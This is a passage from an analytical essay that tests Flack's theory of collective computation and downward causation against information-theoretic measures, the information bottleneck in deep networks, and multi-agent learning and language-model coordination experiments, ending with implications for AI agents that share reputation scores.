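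I(summary; part's next state) − Σ I(each part; part's next state).

A positive result for any part is enough to establish downward causation by their definition.

In an example of our own, three components each choose between two moves, and one always copies the majority of the last round. If the other two choose at random, the summary gives 1 bit about the copier's next move and each component's last move gives about 0.19, so the result is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 bits. If all three always move alike, each component's last move gives the full bit, and the result is 1 − 3 = −2 because the test counts the same information three times. Rosas and colleagues say that a negative result is inconclusive for this reason, but it also means that the test works worst when Flack's condition of agreement is most fully met.

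They ran into this problem with a simulated flock of ten birds. A related test for emergence in general was positive only when the birds' tendency to avoid each other was moderate. When this tendency was weak, the flock's centre moved predictably, but its movement could be predicted too well from the individual birds for the test to be positive.

Rosas and colleagues' measures don't require anyone to perceive the summary. For data collected without an experiment, they say causation should be understood "in the Granger sense", meaning predictive ability.

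The group later moved closer to an account based on interventions in *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which compares higher levels to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the state of each electron in the computer. The paper calls a level causally closed if interventions on its variables are enough to guarantee particular outcomes at the same level. This resembles Flack's condition that S be sufficient to predict the whole, but it concerns how one summary affects another, not how a summary affects the components.

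In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) asks which description of a system gives the most reliable causal relationships. He scores each description from 0 to 1, based on how likely causes make their effects and how rarely the effects happen without them. In one system with eight states, four of the states lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Treating those four as one raises the score from 0.66 to 1, because the description no longer separates states that behave the same way.

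This directly answers Carroll. A higher-level description can be fully reducible and still have stronger causal relationships than the detailed one. But the answer may apply only to descriptions. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports Dewhurst's objection that an earlier version of Hoel's theory offers better explanations, not new causal powers. The survey adds that the method requires knowing both the detailed dynamics and the right coarse-graining, which researchers seldom know.

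Finding the right coarse-graining is hard because there are so many possible ones. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) count 4,140 ways to group eight states and extend Hoel's theory to search all of them. Flack's theory would narrow the search to summaries that components can estimate and use, and Hoel's scores could show whether the summary they use is a good one. Neither Hoel nor Rosas builds on Flack's work, and nobody seems to have combined the approaches.

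### What a rise in mutual information means

Flack herself proposes detecting a new level by checking whether I(S; M | E), the information that summary and behaviour share once the environment is known, rises over time. She suggests that a rise means components are overcoming the limits of their noisy and partial information.

A small example of our own shows a problem with this. Suppose E is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Three members each report what they think E is, and S is the majority report. Since the reports determine S completely, H(S | M, E) is zero and the measure equals H(S | E), the uncertainty about S that remains when E is known. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which leaves 0.48 bits of uncertainty.

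| Members' reports | Majority is right | I(S; M \| E) | Information S gives about E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guesses | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 89.6% | 0.48 bits | 0.52 bits |
| All copy one member who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always right | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In this example, the measure rises exactly as much as S gets worse at tracking the environment. Copying also raises it and makes the members agree perfectly, so a group whose members have stopped thinking independently can look as if it is consolidating. Flack separately requires estimates to be accurate before she speaks of a new level, which would exclude these cases. But then excluding them depends on the accuracy condition, and the rise in mutual information could be misleading.

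The measure can also miss consolidation. The opinion model has no E, and the agents' opinions together always determine which of the five options leads. Apart from ties, the measure across many runs would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, at both the first step and the last. As consensus forms, though, one agent's opinion gives more information about the leading option.

Mutual information also depends on how much the variables happen to vary, so Hoel rejects it as a measure of causation. If S never changed while researchers watched a group, its mutual information with behaviour over that period would be zero, however strongly the members relied on S. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) makes a similar point in reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had noted that mutual information is no greater at the higher level than at the lower one.

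Because mutual information is symmetric, a rise in it cannot show the direction of causation. The three members in the example report once and never see the result, so there is no feedback or downward causation, yet the measure can reach its maximum of 1 bit. A group with feedback could behave differently over time.

### An experiment that would show direction

An experiment could show the direction of causation by changing what components perceive of S while holding everything else fixed. Laboratory markets would be convenient for this, because experimenters could show randomly chosen traders a price slightly above or below the real one without changing the firm's worth, the traders' money or what they know about the firm. As with the voltage clamp, this would break the link by which trading normally sets the price that traders see. If those traders then bid differently from the rest, their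 perception of the price affects their behaviour.

The experimenters would also need to change the real price and check that traders' estimates follow it. Otherwise they would have shown only that beliefs about S matter, not that S does. They could also hide the change from some traders, whose behaviour should then stay the same on Flack's account. If it changed, something other than tuning to the price would be affecting it.

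Measuring the share of traders who respond would help distinguish Flack's weak form of downward causation from her strong form. Producing the same price from different combinations of orders would test Woodward's requirement that a cause have a uniform effect.

The equivalent experiment in macaques would let a monkey watch others signal submission to an animal it has rarely met. If the monkey then gave way to that animal more readily, without the two having interacted again, it would be using something like the group's opinion. The policing knockout did not test this.

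*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) proposes a different intervention, which is to cut all communication between a system's parts and measure how much its dynamics change. This would show how far the system's behaviour depends on interaction, but not whether the parts respond to a summary or only to each other. In the opinion model, for example, cutting communication would stop opinions from changing, even though no agent sees the society's leading opinion.

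## What the theory explains about artificial systems

Flack built her theory on animals, but in 2017 she extended it to artificial neural networks because she saw the line eroding between a network as a scientist's tool for prediction and a network as an intelligence that makes its own predictions. In the second case, the summaries inside the network are endogenous. At a workshop in 2021, she argued more broadly that many interacting parts underlie any intelligence, so studying how collectives solve problems probably helps to explain intelligence in general. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report this argument in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*.

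### Deep neural networks

A deep neural network passes data through a series of layers, each with many simple units. Each unit computes a number from the outputs of the layer below, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the top layer gives the right answers.

Flack drew on two papers about such networks. In the first, Mehta and Schwab showed that each layer coarse-grains what it receives from the layer below. They found that stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of network, correspond exactly to a method physicists use to describe a system at larger and larger scales. Flack noted that this method works best on data with many symmetries. She wondered whether downward causation makes the behaviour of a system's parts more symmetrical, and therefore easier to coarse-grain.

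The second paper was Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It applied a theory called the information bottleneck, in which a good summary keeps what helps to predict the answer and discards the rest. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the networks had at most seven layers and a simple task, sorting inputs into two classes. The layers first gained information about the answer in a fast fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a longer compression phase. Flack compared these phases with the gathering and aggregating phases of collective computation, but pointed out that among the monkeys, the first phase is the slow one.

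The compression phase has since proved less general than it seemed. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reported that three claims do not hold in general: that networks learn in two phases, that compression makes them perform well on new data, and that randomness in training causes compression. Networks compressed if their units' output levelled off at very low and very high inputs. Networks with another common type of unit, whose output keeps rising with its input, did not compress but still handled new data well. The 2019 version adds that networks do discard irrelevant parts of the input, but they do this while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

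Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. In an ordinary network with continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite, so it cannot fall. Researchers get finite numbers by sorting the units' outputs into bins, but the results then depend partly on the choice of bins. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training 375 networks that had layers of units with only two possible outputs. An estimate from N examples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, so they measured only small layers. With 10,000 examples the limit is 13.3 bits, and estimates are reliable for layers of up to about ten units.

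In most of Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments, layers had lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training. One layer in a network that recognized handwritten digits ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits. This suggests that it had reduced the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit, which is a clear case of coarse-graining. But in the networks they describe in detail, the peak came at the very start, when the connections were still random, so some of the later fall may be only the loss of random variation. Networks that compressed more did not consistently do better on new data.

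The evidence from language models is more favourable to the two-phase account. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its layers first gained information and then slowly shed what they did not need for predicting text. Smaller models compressed information poorly late in training. Across six families of models, those closer to optimal compression scored better on six benchmarks. This is a correlation between models, so it doesn't show that compression improved them. The study's measure is a smoothed version of binning, so Nothnagel and Geiger's objection probably applies to it too.

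Some researchers still defend a general two-phase account. In *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) propose that networks fit the data rapidly and then enter a slower "compression or coarse-graining phase". *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) modifies the information bottleneck theory and finds compression with five types of unit. Compression is evidently common, but it is not universal, and it is not a reliable sign that a network will do well on new data. Flack's comparison with collective computation is therefore less secure than it looked in 2017.

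Even if all networks went through a compression phase, that would be evidence of coarse-graining, not of downward causation. Flack wrote that in these networks the output of a layer influences the behaviour of units one or two layers down. This does not happen when an ordinary trained network is in use, because signals run only upward. During training, however, an error signal runs downward from the output, and the change it makes to a connection in a low layer depends on the layers above.

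Whether this is tuning in Flack's sense is debatable. The training procedure calculates separately for each connection how a small change would affect the network's overall error, and the units do not estimate anything about the layers above them. The nearest parallel in Flack's work is the coral reef, whose animals do not estimate its mass either. If the reef is a case of tuning, training may count as the weak form of downward causation. The strong form fits poorly because each connection receives its own correction, so the units have no shared estimate to agree on.

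Some networks do have a downward path while they are running. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the connections carry signals both ways. A language model takes each word it produces as part of its next input, so a result that depends on the whole network affects the lowest layers one step later. A single word is not a slow variable, but the accumulating text is closer to one. The studies of compression examined neither path. They measured how well a layer predicts the right answer, whereas Flack's condition is that a summary predicts the system's own future state.

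### Learning agents

Flack returned to artificial systems in a 2025 article co-authored with Barfuss and twelve others. *Collective cooperative intelligence* argues that complexity scientists and researchers who train groups of learning agents should combine their methods. Barfuss designed its central example and did the analysis, and Flack helped write the text.

In the example, two agents repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a common good. Both do better if both contribute, but each gains immediately by defecting, or leaving the work to the other. Their environment is either prosperous or degraded. Each defector adds 0.1 to the probability that a prosperous environment collapses at the next step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 points per step until the environment recovers, and the probability of recovery is only 0.01 per step. If both defect, the environment therefore takes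 an average of 5 steps to collapse and 100 to recover.

What the agents learn depends on their discount factor, which sets how much weight they give to later rewards. A loss ten steps away counts for about 3% as much as an immediate one when the factor is 0.7, and about 20% as much when it is 0.85. The agents always ended up defecting below 0.7 and cooperating above 0.85. In between, the result depended on how they started.

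Barfuss then changed the discount factor slowly while the agents went on learning. They kept defecting until it rose to about 0.83, then kept cooperating until it fell back to about 0.7. Between those values, their behaviour depended on the past, an effect called hysteresis. Barfuss and colleagues describe it as a form of collective memory and suggest that engineers could use it to store information in a group instead of in each agent.

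This resembles the lock-in Flack warns about, since the agents can keep defecting after conditions have improved enough to sustain cooperation. But they do so because each agent's learned strategy remains the best response to the other's, not because of an outdated summary.

The agents respond to the state of the environment as well as to each other's actions. Their defections affect this state, and it can last much longer than any single choice, so it is somewhat like the mass of a reef. But the model supplies the state to the agents rather than having them compute it, and once the environment has collapsed, nothing they do affects its recovery. The article's supporting text proposes studying how agents' strategies consolidate into slow variables, which would be closer to Flack's theory, but the example does not do this.

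Two pairs of agents with almost identical starting strategies seemed to settle after about 180 steps and stayed there for more than 200. One pair then moved to cooperation and the other to defection. An observer could easily have mistaken the temporary state for a slow variable.

### Groups of language models

Two recent experiments with language models are relevant to Flack's theory, although neither cites her. In the first, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents played a guessing game. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

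The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 83. If all ten guess 8, the total is 80, and if all ten guess 9, it is 90. A group whose members always make the same guess will swing between too low and too high and never reach 83. The group can succeed only if some agents respond differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice on how to search. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents received personas and instructions to consider what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. However, agents in the third condition took on more distinct roles, and it was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together helped predict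 the group's next error.

Riedl concludes that the agents "couple to the aggregate signal" instead of forming ties with particular partners. This sounds close to Flack's theory, and the agents could perceive a group-level variable. But their use of it is not a finding, because the game computed the variable for them and every prompt included an instruction to base their guesses on it. The variable is also not slow, since it can reverse every round.

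One of Riedl's main tests, which uses the approach of Rosas and colleagues, measures whether the group's error predicts the group's next error better than the agents' separate guesses do. It is not their test for downward causation, because it doesn't measure whether the group's error predicts any one agent's next guess. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce, so the positive result depends on pooling the groups. A second test, of how well pairs of agents jointly predict their own next guesses, was significant in 32% of groups.

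The most revealing result for Flack's theory may be that agents based on another model, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning after learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high. The feedback summarized everyone's guesses, and the others had changed theirs, but the stuck agents treated it as if it were about their own guess and could not see how a whole number could satisfy it. Agents can evidently respond to a group-level variable while misunderstanding what it measures, which Flack's weak form of downward causation allows.

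In the second experiment, reported in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents were paired at random and each chose one of two words. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and had no other information about the population. All the agents in a population were copies of the same model. To simulate large populations with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities.

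Populations usually agreed on one word, and group size strongly affected which word they chose. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often populations of different sizes settled on "African".

| Number of agents | Share of populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A word can win in a small group through early luck, but in large groups luck tends to average out, and a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the result. Groups can even reverse their members' individual preferences. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call such results collective misalignment, meaning a mismatch between group and individual preferences, not a conflict with human values.

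The relevant group-level variable is the share of agents using each word. The agents can estimate it only from their last five partners, and such a small sample is unreliable while the population is divided between words. If 60% of the population uses a word, it will be in the majority among five random partners about 68% of the time. The experiment also does not show whether agents treat their memories as evidence about the population or simply respond to recent partners, and the same doubt applies to the macaques.

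Flint and colleagues contrast their work with an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents could see the state of the whole population. Groups above a certain size failed to agree, so seeing the group-level variable does not guarantee consensus.

None of these studies was designed to test Flack's five conditions for effective downward causation, but the next table compares the three examples of interacting agents with those conditions.

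| | Barfuss and colleagues | Riedl | Flint and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level variable | State of the environment | Whether the total is too high or too low | Share of agents using each word |
| Can agents perceive it? | Yes, the model supplies it | Yes, the game supplies it | Only through five recent encounters |
| Use | Built into the model | Prompts require it | Not tested separately from responses to partners |
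| Prediction | Not tested | Weak evidence from pooled groups | Not tested |
| Robustness | Not tested for the environment, though strategies persist as the discount factor changes | Not tested by disturbing the groups | Calculations for very large groups show that consensus on the favoured word is usually stable |
| Agreement | Guaranteed, since both agents see the same state | Guaranteed, since all receive the same feedback | Complete once all memories contain the same word |
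| Rising mutual information | Not tested | Not tested as estimates converge | Not tested |

### Implications for groups of AI agents

If Flack's theory applies to AI agents that share a summary, it has practical consequences for how people test and use those agents. These consequences are inferences from the theory, and neither Riedl nor Flint and colleagues tested them directly.

Testing agents one at a time could miss behaviour that depends on the summary. Suppose agents buy goods for people and choose sellers by a reputation score, which the market computes from the agents' own ratings. An agent that always picks the seller with the higher score looks sensible when tested alone. But if every agent does this, a good seller with a few unlucky early ratings may get no more customers, and so no new ratings to correct its score.

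To find this problem, developers would need to test the agents and the score together, at several group sizes. In the Llama result, for example, a test with five agents would have missed the reversal that appeared with six. Developers could also alter the score that some agents see, as in the proposed market experiment, to measure how strongly the score influences their choices.

Copies of one model may also agree too closely. They often have similar data and computing power, so Flack would expect their estimates to converge. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Even when their information is correct, they can fail because they all respond to it in the same way, as in Riedl's game. Giving them personas may help, but the evidence is mixed. Personas made no significant difference to the success of GPT-4.1 groups, while 71% of Qwen3 groups succeeded with personas and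 51% without.

Finally, an outdated summary could mislead all the agents at once. Suppose a seller's score is the percentage of good purchases among its last 100. One seller falls from 90% good to 50%, while a rival stays at 70%. After k more purchases, the first seller's expected score is 90 − 0.4k, so it stays above the rival's for 50 purchases. Agents that rely on the shared score will all keep choosing the worse seller and then leave it at the same time, whereas agents that relied on their own experience would notice the change at different times.

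A score based on the last ten purchases would correct itself after about five but would fluctuate more by chance. The best number of purchases to count also depends on how fast the agents act. Millhouse and colleagues report that David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute warned at the 2021 workshop that AI systems could operate on very different time scales from people, leading to events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A score that updates once a day may be adequate for human shoppers but badly out of date for agents that make thousands of purchases an hour.
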